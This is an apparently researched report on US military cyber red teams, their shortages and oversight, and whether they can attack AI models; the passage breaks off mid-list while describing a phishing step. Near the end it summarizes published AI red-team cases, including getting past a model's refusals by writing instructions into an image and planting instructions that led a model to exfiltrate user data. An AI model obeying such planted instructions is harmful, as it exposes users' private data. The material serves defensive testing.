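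At the time, DVIDS (2026) described the office's red team as "one of only five" that Cyber Command had accredited for full-spectrum cyber and physical assessments. That figure probably counts only teams that can break into buildings as well as networks, since ten teams held certificates in 2019. DOT&E credited the team with more than 200 events in fiscal 2018. HigherGov, a company that compiles government spending data, summarizes an Army budget line as including money for an "Army Acquisition Red Team", probably the same team, and for tools to test Army AI against realistic threats.

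The Army's other well-known red team, the 2nd Battalion of the 1st Information Operations Command at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, has closed. The Army activated the battalion in 2006 and shut it down on December 31, 2024 (Alvarez, 2024, *1st Information Operations Command battalion inactivates*). The rest of the command closed in May 2025, thirty years to the day after the Army set up the command's predecessor, according to the U.S. Army's *Echoes of influence*.

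DefenseScoop (2025) linked the closure to a plan to create three regional detachments for information operations. The red team had never fit well with that work. An Army Cyber Command official told Task & Purpose that the old command had been "a parking space for cyber red teaming" before the practice became common in the military.

The battalion's mission went to the Cyber Protection Brigade at Fort Eisenhower, Georgia. Alvarez doesn't mention certification, and a certificate belongs to a particular team, so the brigade may have had to qualify again. A program manager who used the Fort Belvoir team in 2023 would need to check whether the brigade is certified before asking it for the same service.

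The Navy's Atlantic team works more like a consultancy. In 2018 it had 13 government employees and added contractors when demand rose. Its customers included the Defense Health Agency and US Special Operations Command, and it supported both developmental and operational tests of systems containing information technology. It also tested wireless links on ships and aircraft.

The team grew out of the center's network defense service. Its director, Jason Jurand, told DVIDS that tricking users was the easiest and most reliable way in: "We've never had a phishing campaign that failed." A team like this could probably get into a weapon program by tricking its staff, without learning anything about how the weapon identifies targets.

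### How a program gets a team

If the Army's reconnaissance drone were ready for its adversarial test, the program office, or the test organization working with it, would ask for a certified red team. The team wouldn't have to come from the Army, since the Navy's team also has customers outside the Navy. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the Pentagon's acquisition office is supposed to ensure that programs bring in red teams as early as possible, when a flaw in the drone's radio would still be cheap to fix.

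The program can book the team directly unless the test might overlap with the work of Cyber Command's own forces, for example because the drone's ground station is on a network that those forces are defending. In that case, Cyber Command's force management office tells the headquarters that runs and defends the department's network, now called the Cyber Defense Command, to find a team.

Even for a direct booking, the service that owns the red team must coordinate the operation with Cyber Command. The service's own cyber commander does this for training and assessments, while a designated acquisition organization does it for a penetration test of something the department is buying.

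Two programs may also want the same team in the same month. The instruction requires the department's chief information officer to set up a way to rank requests, with help from DOT&E and the teams' owners. By July 10 each year, the owners must report the requests they couldn't meet.

The service or agency that owns a red team funds its training and tools, and the drone's program office pays for the drone's test. DOT&E oversees the scheduling, planning and reporting of tests for systems on its oversight list, but it doesn't necessarily pay for the red teams in those tests. It does pay for red teams in other settings through its Cyber Assessment Program.

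### What the Cyber Assessment Program pays for

Congress directed DOT&E to assess how well forces can carry out their missions under cyberattack, and the program began in fiscal 2003. It mainly tests commands and their networks in large exercises. The program pays certified red teams to play a realistic enemy and separately pays people from the operational test agencies and government-sponsored research centers to plan the assessments, collect data and report the results. Without these assessors, an exercise might show that the red team got in but not how the intrusion affected the mission.

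The program's red teams may break in before an exercise begins and wait, as a capable state would. In longer campaigns, teams have used access gained in one command's region to attack another's. Other teams try to enter secure buildings, because someone who reaches a computer in person may bypass defenses that face the internet.

DOT&E lists 72 events and campaigns for fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025:

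| Kind of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Special capabilities and projects | 17 |
| Effects on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative network assessments, joint attack-and-defense sessions and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Cyber, electronic and other non-kinetic weapons | 12 |
| Physical security | 9 |
| Long-running network campaigns | 6 |

Some of this work affects purchases. The commander of the 16th Air Force asked DOT&E to assess the risk of extending a commercially run computer service from a few bases to the whole department, and used the assessment in approving the expansion. But the commands that host exercises still limit what the attackers may do. In fiscal 2025, they allowed controlled, low-impact effects and were wary of anything that might disrupt training.

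Only one of the 72 entries is labeled as an assessment of AI or machine learning, while the Joint Fires Network had six assessments. Other entries may have involved systems that contain AI, but DOT&E was still developing methods and tools for attacking AI that year and held three working groups on the subject.

### Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network

The Joint Fires Network is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, so that a Navy ship could fire at a target an Air Force aircraft had found. US Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China, has made the network a priority. An attacker who got into it might hide a target from all users or send them the wrong coordinates.

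The Cyber Assessment Program carried out its six assessments with the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which helped develop the network. Some took place during major exercises in the Pacific, where operators were using the network alongside many other systems. The program also took part in two of the network's own experiments, probably those in December 2024 and May 2025, judging by their numbering.

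According to DOT&E, these assessments identified potential vulnerabilities while the system was still evolving, early enough that the developers could start fixing them and the findings could influence the design. Results from the experiments also helped the network get approval for a cross-domain solution, a controlled link that passes data between networks with different classification levels. The Senate Appropriations Committee received two reports on the network during the year.

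This series of assessments is better than a single attack just before fielding because each one could check the repairs from the one before. DOT&E doesn't say whether any did. It also doesn't publish the number of vulnerabilities, their severity or how many the developers fixed.

It also calls the six "independent cyber assessments" without saying how many were adversarial. The Cyber Assessment Program also runs cooperative sessions, in which attackers and defenders share what they find and fix problems almost immediately. A certified red team probably took part in at least some of the six, but the public account doesn't name one.

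In its account of the assessments, DOT&E doesn't mention any attack on software that ranks or recommends targets, such as using decoys to push false targets up the list. It lists the Joint Fires Network and AI as separate subjects of special assessment, which suggests but doesn't prove that the six assessments mostly or entirely tested the network itself.

### The LRASM 1.1 anti-ship missile

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), launched from an F/A-18E/F fighter or a B-1B bomber, flies to an initial point with the help of GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship and steer into it. DOT&E doesn't say whether a machine-learning model identifies the ship, but testers face a similar question either way: can an enemy make the missile miss its target or attack the wrong ship?

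The Navy fielded version 1.1 in November 2023, before its main operational test, because the Pacific Fleet urgently needed such a weapon. The fleet had first stated that need in 2008. The table shows the tests that followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | DOT&E issues a classified report on fielding the missile early |
| November 2023 | The Navy fields version 1.1 |
| July 2024 | The Navy begins collecting data for the operational test |
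| March 2025 | DOT&E approves the full test plan; Navy fighters launch seven missiles at a moving target at sea |
| May 2025 | The Navy holds the cooperative cyber test |
| October to December 2025 | Expected date of the adversarial cyber test |

The cooperative test took place 18 months after the Navy fielded the missile, and the adversarial test was due about two years after fielding. The Navy may have run earlier cyber tests during development, but any serious flaw the operational testers found in these two tests would have been in missiles already in service.

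DOT&E's annual report came out in March 2026 but covers the year that ended in September 2025, so it lists the adversarial test as still to come. The outcome doesn't appear to be public. DOT&E planned to cover it, along with the flight tests and simulations, in a classified report in fiscal 2026, and that report may never have a detailed public version.

A cyber red team could affect the missile's choice of target without touching its sensors, for example by altering the information about enemy ships that the Navy loads before launch. An enemy captain might instead change how the ship looks to the missile, or sail close to a merchant vessel. Testers are more likely to try these tactics in flight tests and simulations, which a different group may run. DOT&E judged the seven-missile test more demanding than earlier ones, but wrote that the flights so far had taken place in benign conditions.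 It expected future flights to include more realistic threats.

The Navy is also developing a successor to LRASM 1.1, called LRASM C-3, with a longer range, a new long-distance communication link and an improved library of targets. The link gives an attacker another possible way in, so the cyber tests of version 1.1 aren't enough to cover C-3. Another Navy missile, the AARGM-ER, had a cooperative cyber test in April 2024, but its software has changed so much since then that DOT&E may require more cooperative testing before the adversarial assessment.

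### What outsiders can't find out

The accounts of both systems leave out which team attacked them. This seems to be common practice. The Air Force's operational test agency completed two adversarial assessments of the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, and DOT&E's account doesn't name the red team either. There may be good security reasons for this, but an outsider who doesn't know which team attacked the Joint Fires Network can't check whether the team's certificate was current or whether anyone on the team knew how to attack a machine-learning model.

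It can also be hard to tell whether there was a separate attack. For the Navy's new airborne radar jammer, the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, DOT&E based its cyber assessment on a supply chain study and developmental test results, in line with the approved plan. The developmental tests may have included a hard attack, but the public summary doesn't show whether they did.

DOT&E stops overseeing some other systems before their testing ends. In July 2025 it stopped overseeing operational tests of the Navy's Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a ship-launched anti-ship missile. The Navy intends to finish those tests in fiscal 2027, but DOT&E won't assess the missile's cyber survivability. Staff cuts since May 2025 have also limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight, according to GAO (2026), Congress's auditing agency.

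Even the published evidence has become harder to find. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has since posted copies. The Pentagon described this as a security measure. The files were still at their old addresses in mid-August. The site's link to the current list of systems under oversight now requires a government access card.

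## Are there enough certified red teams?

There are almost certainly too few certified red teams, though the public record doesn't show how many more the Pentagon needs. DOT&E has repeatedly reported shortages of people, skills or tools since fiscal 2019. It pays for red teams through its Cyber Assessment Program, so it has an interest in asking for more of them. But the Inspector General, who has no such interest, reached much the same conclusion.

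### The official record

A March 2020 audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General comes closest to comparing what customers asked for with what they got. The auditors found that the ten teams accredited by September 2019 had not met current mission requests and would not meet future ones as demand grew. The public summary doesn't give the number of missions that the teams turned down. The auditors blamed the lack of a single office to coordinate and rank the teams' missions, and the department's failure to work out what staff each team needed. They recommended a department-wide analysis to set the number of teams and a minimum size for each. The Pentagon agreed and said it would draw on assessments that Congress had required in the fiscal 2020 defense act, including a joint assessment under section 1660.

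DOT&E watches red teams in exercises and tests, and its findings are judgments about their workload and quality. Its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 described a widening gap between the teams' abilities and those of hostile states. The table shows DOT&E's later findings, from *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal 2021, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the annual report for fiscal 2025.

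| Fiscal year | Assessment events | Staffing | Success in breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | "Stretched thin by high demand" | Teams had difficulty disrupting missions where well-trained defenders used strict access controls |
| 2022 | 49 | Persistent shortfalls; rapid loss of experienced operators | Teams routinely breached perimeters, but made no headway at two or more commands |
| 2023 | 50, without long campaigns | Under-staffed; many mid-level and master operators gone | Defenders stopped more attacks early, but teams that got inside generally succeeded |
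| 2025 | 72 | More capability and capacity needed | Access harder to gain and keep |

The number of events rose by 60% between 2021 and 2025, but the pandemic had cut back exercises in 2021, and a tabletop exercise takes far less of a red team's time than a network attack. In fiscal 2021 DOT&E also paid for long-running attacks at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators available that it called these operations more "part-time" than persistent.

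### What Congress asked for in section 1507

Congress returned to the subject in December 2023 with Section 1507 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*. It gave four officials 90 days to review whether the department had carried out the recommendations that followed the earlier joint assessment, and what obstacles it had faced. The four were the defense secretary's principal cyber adviser, the chief information officer, the director of DOT&E and the commander of Cyber Command.

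They then had until 180 days after the act became law to submit a plan for giving the teams enough capacity to meet current and projected demand across the department. The plan had to cover funding, people, infrastructure and access to information, including what the teams would need to imitate adversaries that use AI. It also had to update the joint standards for training, staffing and equipping the teams.

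DOT&E listed section 1507 as complete in its fiscal 2025 report. Neither the review nor the plan appears to be public, and the act required the officials to send the plan only to the congressional defense committees. "Complete" presumably means that DOT&E had submitted its required documents. It can't mean that the teams had enough capacity, because DOT&E wrote in the same report that they needed more.

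The act also requires DOT&E to publish an update in every annual report until January 2031, covering shortfalls, gaps common to the services' teams and lessons for training. The fiscal 2025 report came out in March 2026, after the act's January 31 deadline. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more certified red teams and more assessment teams, all fully staffed. It lists missing expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio links and AI. But neither this chapter nor the one on the Cyber Assessment Program gives the number of teams, operators or vacancies, so an outsider can't tell whether the shortage is worse than it was in 2021.

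The red teams' owners must also report unmet requests each July, but none of these figures appears to be public. A total alone would be hard to interpret, because a program manager who expects a refusal may never ask, another may ask three teams for the same test, and a request for two days of help would count as much as one for six months. It would be more useful to know how many days of work the teams turned down, and whether the program then delayed each test, shortened it or went ahead without a red team.

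### Teams and programs: a rough ratio

DOT&E had 265 systems under oversight in September 2024, according to its *Executive Summary* for that year, and 173 a year later. With ten teams, that would be about 27 systems per team in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The Pentagon added no operators; the load fell by a third on paper because DOT&E had reviewed its oversight list, dropped some programs and merged others.

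The ratio is misleading in other ways too. The figure of ten teams dates from 2019, teams have opened and closed since then, and they differ in size. Most systems on the list don't need an adversarial test in any given year. DOT&E assessed the survivability of only 12 systems in fiscal 2025, or about one per team. But the list leaves out exercises and most small programs. The Army's Redstone Arsenal team alone supported more events in fiscal 2018 than there were systems on the 2025 list.

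Working time is a better measure of capacity. DOT&E says an ordinary exercise or test lasts one to two weeks. If a two-week attack takes another two weeks of planning and reporting, a team that runs one test at a time could do 13 a year, and ten teams could do 130. In fiscal 2023, three red teams took part in one campaign of about six months against two combatant commands. If all three had worked on it full time, it would have taken the place of about 20 ordinary tests. They probably assigned only some of their people, but every long, realistic attack still leaves less time for other systems.

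### Why the teams are short of people

Exercises and weapon tests compete for the same operators, and demand for both has grown. Several combatant commands have begun to treat exercises as rehearsals for real missions, with a more capable enemy. DOT&E named two more sources of demand in fiscal 2022. The Space Force was building its own teams of cyber defenders, who would come from the same small pool of skilled people, and Cyber Command needed expert testers for its new set of cyber weapons and tools.

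Meanwhile, experienced operators were leaving. Private companies offered them high salaries and the chance to work from home, which became more common during the pandemic. By fiscal 2023 the teams had lost many of their master-level operators and many of the journeymen, the trained people one level below. DOT&E expected replacing them to take many years and much more money. The losses also leave fewer people to teach new recruits. Setting up a new team is slow too, and even the Coast Guard's quick certification took almost three years.

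The Pentagon has about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in almost 440 organizations that conduct cyberspace operations, according to GAO. Even if ten red teams had 100 members each, which is probably generous, they would make up less than 2% of that total. But the 61,000 include people who run and defend networks, and moving them to red teams would create gaps elsewhere. Few of them could break into a well-defended network without long training.

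Secrecy also limits what a fully staffed team can do. Much of the intelligence on advanced attackers is too highly classified for testers to use fully, and some weapon programs require special access beyond an ordinary clearance. The owner of a sensitive network may also be slow to approve an attack. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E was working with these owners to get red teams timely approval, which suggests that delays had been a problem.

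### Stronger defenses or weaker attackers?

The 2025 finding that red teams have more trouble getting in could be good news. In Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019), Robert Behler, then DOT&E's director, had already reported a growing number of cases in which red teams had more difficulty penetrating networks or keeping their access. DOT&E reported the heavy losses of experienced operators several years later, so those losses probably don't fully explain the difficulty.

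There is also direct evidence of better defense. In fiscal 2022, red teams at at least two combatant commands couldn't penetrate the headquarters network, or couldn't move around in it after testers gave them access. DOT&E also found that commands almost always did better when it assessed them again. But red teams attack these networks most often, so their defenders have had years to learn from the results, unlike those of a weapon program facing its first adversarial test.

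It is also plausible that the attackers were weaker. In fiscal 2021 DOT&E compared the red teams with what intelligence agencies reported about advanced adversaries. The most common gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules and poor planning of the whole campaign. The loss of master operators must have made some of these gaps worse. But teams that got past the perimeter in fiscal 2023 usually achieved their aims, so they could still do damage.

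Outside experts could distinguish between the two explanations by attacking a network that an ordinary team had just failed to breach. If the experts got in quickly, the network wasn't as secure as it had seemed. DOT&E already borrows master-level operators from government-sponsored laboratories, universities and companies, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

A shortage of certified red teams matters for weapon programs because a weak red team makes a system look more secure than it is. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged half of the 12 systems it assessed to be survivable, compared with 30% over the previous nine years. The sample is small and the judgments also cover threats other than cyberattack, but either better systems or weaker red teams would raise the figure.

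### Can recruitment and automation close the gap?

In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E recommended much higher pay, faster hiring and more work from home for experienced operators. A year later it still called hiring and retention a primary concern, and in fiscal 2025 it was still asking for full staffing. The public reports don't show how much of this advice the Pentagon took, so it's unclear from them whether it would have worked. Operators can't normally attack a secret network from home, which limits how much of their work they could do there.

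Experts borrowed from other organizations help with the hardest jobs and have supported cyber tests of the F-35 fighter. But demand for them has also grown every year, and their employers compete with the same private companies for staff.

Shared tools seem to offer a smaller but more certain gain. The Inspector General recommended a common baseline in 2020, and DOT&E sponsors a working group for this purpose. In fiscal 2023 the group supported a common way to control attack software, automatic recording of what a team does, and a tool that changes the software's signature so that virus scanners don't recognize it. Automatic recording may save the most time, because operators had been writing up their actions by hand. Without the signature changer, sharing would let defenders who learned to recognize one team's software recognize every team's.

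Automated security validation goes further by running a library of known attack techniques against a network and recording which ones the defenses block or detect. The software can repeat the same attacks every week, which no red team has time to do, and show whether last month's repair still works. It is much worse at inventing attacks that aren't in its library. A program could use it to find and fix known weaknesses before a red team arrives, so that the team can spend its two weeks on harder ones. Congress ordered a demonstration of such tools in section 1529 of the fiscal 2022 defense act, and DOT&E listed the demonstration as complete in fiscal 2024. The results don't appear to be public.

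By 2026, AI agents could also carry out parts of an attack, such as mapping a network, writing code to exploit a flaw and deciding what to try next. DOT&E began a project in fiscal 2023 to automate red teams' tasks, and said the project might include AI to plan and carry out assessments. Two years later it listed AI-enhanced tools among the improvements it wanted for the teams.

If an agent halved the two weeks on the network in the four-week test described above, the test would take three weeks, and a team could do four tests in the time it now needs for three. Ten teams could then do the work of about thirteen. An agent that also drafted the plan and the report would save more time. The agent wouldn't shorten the wait for a network owner's approval, and might lengthen it, because the owner would want to know what the agent could do without an operator's consent. It also wouldn't save much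 time in a campaign meant to stay hidden for six months.

These are assumptions, because no measured results for AI agents in certified red teams appear to be public. The closest result is from fiscal 2021, when analysts led by DOT&E used machine learning to search records of defense network traffic and found previously undetected problems. That work did not involve attacking a network, and DOT&E gave no figures for the time saved. To measure an agent's value, the Pentagon could have two equally skilled teams attack copies of the same network, with only one of them using the agent. It would need to compare the hours the operators worked and the weaknesses each team found, and count how often the agent strayed outside the systems it had permission to attack.

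## Who checks that the simulated attacker resembles a real one?

A red team with enough skilled people can still imitate the wrong enemy. When testers use a copy of an enemy missile, someone has to confirm that it behaves like the original. The public rules describe a looser check on a cyber red team's methods. For simulated attacks on AI, there may be very little intelligence to check them against.

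### From intelligence report to attack

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) studies how foreign hackers work, partly from intercepted signals, and writes profiles of the important groups. Under the Department of Defense instruction on red teams, it also sends the chiefs of the certified teams reports on the hackers' methods. The military services have their own intelligence centers, which forecast what foreign weapons will be able to do.

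Analysts collect the threats relevant to a particular weapon program in a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, or VOLT. The VOLT replaced an older document, according to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*, and DOT&E was still using the name "VOLT" in March 2026. AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, which relies on an earlier edition of the purchasing rules, says that the service or agency buying the system produces the report. The DIA validates it for certain major programs, and the buyer validates it for the rest. Programs on DOT&E's oversight list need their own report unless both DOT&E and the official in charge of the program's milestones waive it. If the Army's reconnaissance drone stayed off that list, the Army could end up both writing and validating the drone's threat report.

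DoD's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires programs to plan for the threat at least ten years after the system first becomes operational. Analysts also set critical intelligence parameters, which are levels of enemy performance that would stop the system from doing its job. For an anti-tank missile, one parameter might be the thickness of enemy armor. If the enemy passes one of these levels, the program manager must call a meeting of the board that decides on design changes.

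The test plan then lists the types of threat to test against, based on the report. In the Air Force, the program's intelligence analysts specify these types with the test manager and the operational test agency, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025). A test range or red team then has to supply something that behaves like each one.

Finally, someone has to approve the simulated attacker for use. Validation determines how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use, and accreditation is the official decision to use it for that purpose. DOT&E told testers to compare a model's predictions with live data, if possible, before accrediting it. That guidance is now part of DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024).

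The 2020 instruction requires validation and accreditation for every "threat representation" in an operational test. Its examples are simulations, real foreign equipment and stand-ins for enemy weapons, but not a red team's methods. For exercises, the red-team instruction makes DOT&E, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders responsible for portraying credible cyber threats. Neither document requires anyone to compare a red team's actions with a DIA profile step by step. Such a comparison would be hard to make in advance, because a good red team changes its plan when the defenders respond.

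### The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity

In 2000, DOT&E and the DIA set up the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), a joint office to connect intelligence analysts with testers. DIA analysts, engineers and modelers work there. TETRA oversees the validation of copies, including estimates of how far each might differ from the real weapon. In fiscal 2025 it supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 fighter and B-21 bomber, according to DOT&E. Its database has details of more than 2,000 simulations, targets, stand-ins and pieces of foreign equipment that testers can use.

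Testing against a real enemy weapon is better than testing against a copy. TETRA lists the 50 pieces of foreign equipment that testers most want and works with the intelligence agencies to get them. When they can't get a weapon, TETRA gives the people building a copy the best available estimates of what it can do.

In fiscal 2025, TETRA also gave DOT&E's staff more than 75 briefings on cyber threats and supplied intelligence on active attackers for tests of the Patriot air defense system's command network. It reviewed the VOLT report for one program, which DOT&E doesn't name, to cover weaknesses that AI and other new technologies introduce.

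But most of TETRA's AI work concerns AI in electronic warfare, including enemy systems that use it. TETRA looked at 38 such projects and produced 19 reports, partly to help build models of enemy systems. That work helps testers find out whether an American radar can cope with an enemy jammer that learns, but not how an enemy would attack an American AI model. DOT&E's account of the year mentions no validated simulation of an enemy who poisons training data or disguises a tank from an image classifier, and TETRA was still setting up its board on AI threats.

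The closest example involves the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, which uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures found that during tests it could imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the lidar. This attack targets an autonomous system's inputs, but it is also an ordinary physical threat, so analysts can estimate the laser's power and range much as they would for any other weapon.

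### Why attacks on AI are harder to copy

Validated models are scarce even for threats that intelligence agencies have studied for decades. According to DOT&E, recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two threat models validated for use in operational tests. DOT&E wants more models of anti-ship missiles and of the radars on the ships and aircraft that launch them. Analysts can watch a missile in flight tests and sometimes obtain one, but DOT&E says that the most capable rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them.

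An enemy could attack the drone's vehicle recognizer with a newly designed pattern, and analysts might have nothing to observe until the enemy paints it on a tank. The poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues documented were mostly civilian. If intelligence agencies have caught a foreign military attacking an American model, the case doesn't appear to be public.

Published research shows that many attacks are possible, but not that any army has practiced them or could make them work in the field. DOT&E says the Cyber Assessment Program developed new attacks on AI in fiscal 2023 to keep up with adversaries, but doesn't say whether any adversary was known to use them.

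The ten-year rule makes this worse. If the drone became operational in 2027, its threat report would have to cover attacks in 2037. An analyst can make a reasonable guess about the armor of 2037, because tanks take years to design and stay in service for decades, but a forecast of attacks on machine learning that far ahead would be close to speculation.

Analysts also have to guess what the enemy knows about the model. Suppose a printed pattern hides a tank from a drone on 5% of passes if the pattern's designer has only read the sales brochure, 30% if the designer practiced on a similar public model, and 80% if the designer has the model file from a crashed drone. Any of these rates could be correct, depending on what the enemy knows, so a test that reports only one of them relies on an assumption about that knowledge. It would be more useful to report all three and let analysts estimate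 how likely each case is. They would have to revise the estimate whenever the Army lost a drone over enemy territory, because the enemy might have recovered the model file.

### Copying a known enemy or searching for any weakness

The red-team instruction allows both approaches. An exercise aggressor should copy a particular enemy, while an acquisition tester uses methods based on real threats to exploit any weaknesses they find.

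The main argument for copying a real attacker's methods is that commanders want to know whether that attacker could succeed. If a team using the methods of a Chinese hacking group can't reach the targeting headquarters' servers, the commander has learned something about that group. Defenders also practice against techniques they are likely to face. And a team with two weeks can't try most attacks, so intelligence about real attackers gives it a sensible way to choose among them.

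A red team can only copy the methods it knows about. The SolarWinds intruders, discovered in December 2020, used new techniques to get into commercial networks and erase their traces, and they stayed for months. A red team working strictly from earlier profiles of attackers would not have tried those techniques. Even when analysts know an enemy's best methods, secrecy can prevent them from telling the red team.

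Open search also lets testers use an AI model's parameters and training data, which the enemy may never get, to look for the worst failures directly. If a skilled team with full access can't find a workable disguise for a tank, an enemy with less access will probably struggle too, although it might think of something the team didn't.

A search of this kind nearly always finds some way to fool the model, but a program manager can fairly object that no enemy will ever adjust individual pixels inside the drone's camera. If the team reports 40 ways to fool the model without saying which ones matter, the developers may spend a year fixing ten that pose no real threat.

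For AI, the team should probably look for any weakness first, and analysts should then use intelligence to estimate what an enemy would need to exploit each one. An attack that requires only a can of paint should go to a field test even if no enemy has been seen using it. One that requires control of the camera's internal software could wait, or go to the certified cyber team. Simple attacks deserve particular attention because, in fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks sent by radio critically disrupted missions.

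Copying real attackers makes more sense for the network around the model, where intelligence agencies have years of evidence about real intruders. It is also better for training defenders, because they can't prepare for every conceivable attack.

### Longer campaigns on live networks

An ordinary exercise is too short for a red team to imitate a patient enemy, whatever methods it uses. DOT&E therefore pays for longer attacks, now called Persistent Cyberspace Operations. A certified team quietly looks for a way into a live network, then gains higher privileges and moves to other systems. When an exercise starts, the certified team hands its access to the team playing the enemy, which can begin from inside the network.

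Year-round attacks needed permission from the commands involved. In fiscal 2014 the leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved ground rules that DOT&E proposed, and Pacific Command approved year-round operations on its own networks the following year. DOT&E later reported that long operations at commands including Pacific and Northern Command had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. This is good evidence that the length of an operation matters, though it comes from the office that proposed the long operations, and the vulnerabilities aren't public.

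The campaigns can also continue when exercises can't be held. DOT&E reported that the Army's Threat Systems Management Office kept attacking the networks of six combatant commands remotely during the pandemic in fiscal 2020.

A long campaign can copy an enemy's aims as well as its techniques. In the six-month campaign of fiscal 2023, the teams worked in several regions, on the networks of headquarters and the units below them. The two commands under attack set the objectives, and the specific targets came from real cyber intelligence. Without that intelligence, a team might spend six months on whatever was easiest to reach.

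More time would be especially valuable for testing AI. If the Army retrained the drone's model every three months, a two-week test would usually fall between two rounds of training. A six-month campaign would cover about two rounds, so the team could find out whether altered photographs planted in the first month got through the Army's checks and changed the model. The team would need permission to do this on a copy, to avoid putting a deliberately damaged model on a drone in service.

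### What exercise rules leave out

A real enemy would do damage after getting into a network, so a realistic simulation has to include the damage as well as the break-in. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E wrote that every exercise it took part in had a red team, but that the organizers seldom let troops experience realistic cyber effects because they were wary of disrupting the training. DOT&E thought this gave false confidence to troops and leaders, who never practiced detecting such an attack and fighting on.

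Nextgov's *Combatant commands vulnerable to cyber attacks* (2017) had already reported DOT&E's advice to reduce restrictions on realistic testing and hold "fight-through" events, in which a command must carry out its mission during an attack. Indo-Pacific Command later led a shift toward mission rehearsals, a step in that direction.

Organizers can also simulate the damage. In some exercises, a red-team representative tells the controllers what an intrusion would have done, and the controllers write that into the scenario. DOT&E has a wargame for leaders that includes disruptions too severe for an exercise, and DOT&E can use a closed range for attacks that would endanger a live network.

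The controllers might tell the targeting headquarters that the model has missed six launchers. The staff could then practice working without the model, but the announcement would prevent the most important test, which is whether the officers would have noticed the error themselves.

Aviation offers a better precedent. Aircraft carry transponders that help friendly forces identify them, and DOT&E has studied what happens when an attacker interferes with the signals. By fiscal 2023 it had developed a way to reproduce the effects safely in aircraft during exercises, so that crews could experience them in flight. Testers could do something similar with the targeting model by feeding false labels to the officers' screens during an exercise, with a switch to restore the real labels and a block on any live strike.

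## Can a network penetration team find a model's weaknesses?

A certified cyber red team could feed false labels to the targeting officers' screens without knowing what would make the model itself produce a false label. Someone has to attack the model to find that out. Researchers disagree about whether network teams can learn this as an extra skill or whether it is a separate trade.

### One field or two?

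Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that network teams should absorb AI red-teaming. Most of them are at Carnegie Mellon University, some at its Pentagon-sponsored Software Engineering Institute. They say an enemy doesn't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the software around it, so a team that attacks only one of them isn't imitating an enemy. They add that network teams already have rules of engagement, methods for choosing which attacker to copy, procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools, and have adapted to big changes before, such as cloud computing. Starting again for AI, they argue, would be slower and more expensive. CISA, a federal cybersecurity agency, takes much the same view in *AI Red Teaming*, which treats the work as part of the software testing that engineers have done for more than forty years.

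Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software. Its supporters want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They worry that habits from network security will impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), gives them some support in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which states that AI requires assessment methods and tools that are still emerging.

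These positions conflict less than they seem to. An enemy doesn't care which kind of weakness it exploits, which is a good reason to attack the whole drone in one test. But a tester who can steal a password can't necessarily do the mathematics needed to find a model's weaknesses.

### What two sets of evidence show

Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported planning with the system's owner, scanning or break-ins through ordinary software. The papers come from an earlier Carnegie Mellon review, which Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025) summarizes.

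Some of this large split may come from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about network specialists attacking a model could easily end up in the AI group. Certified military teams also publish very little. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two research communities barely overlap, but weaker evidence about what the operators at Redstone Arsenal can do.

Microsoft's experience is closer to actual practice. By October 2024 its AI red team, which grew out of the company's existing red teams, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both images and text usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the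 team wrote the instructions across a picture, a technique a network penetration tester could try without special training.

Some of the flaws had nothing to do with AI. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server access the company's internal resources. The product's owners updated the tool and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run them. The script sent out private user data. Someone who knew only networks or only models would probably have missed some of the steps in that attack.

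Bullwinkel and colleagues are describing their own work, though, and they don't report how often each method succeeded. Most of their examples are language models, which accept instructions from almost anyone. The Army drone's vehicle recognizer takes no instructions, so an attacker can't manipulate it with clever wording. The simple attacks on it use mud and netting, and how well those work on any particular model is an open question.

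### Two attacks on the same drone

A network team would attack the recognizer roughly like this:

1. It sends a maintainer a convincing link to a false login page and captures the password.
2. It logs in to the server that distributes updates and looks for the model file.
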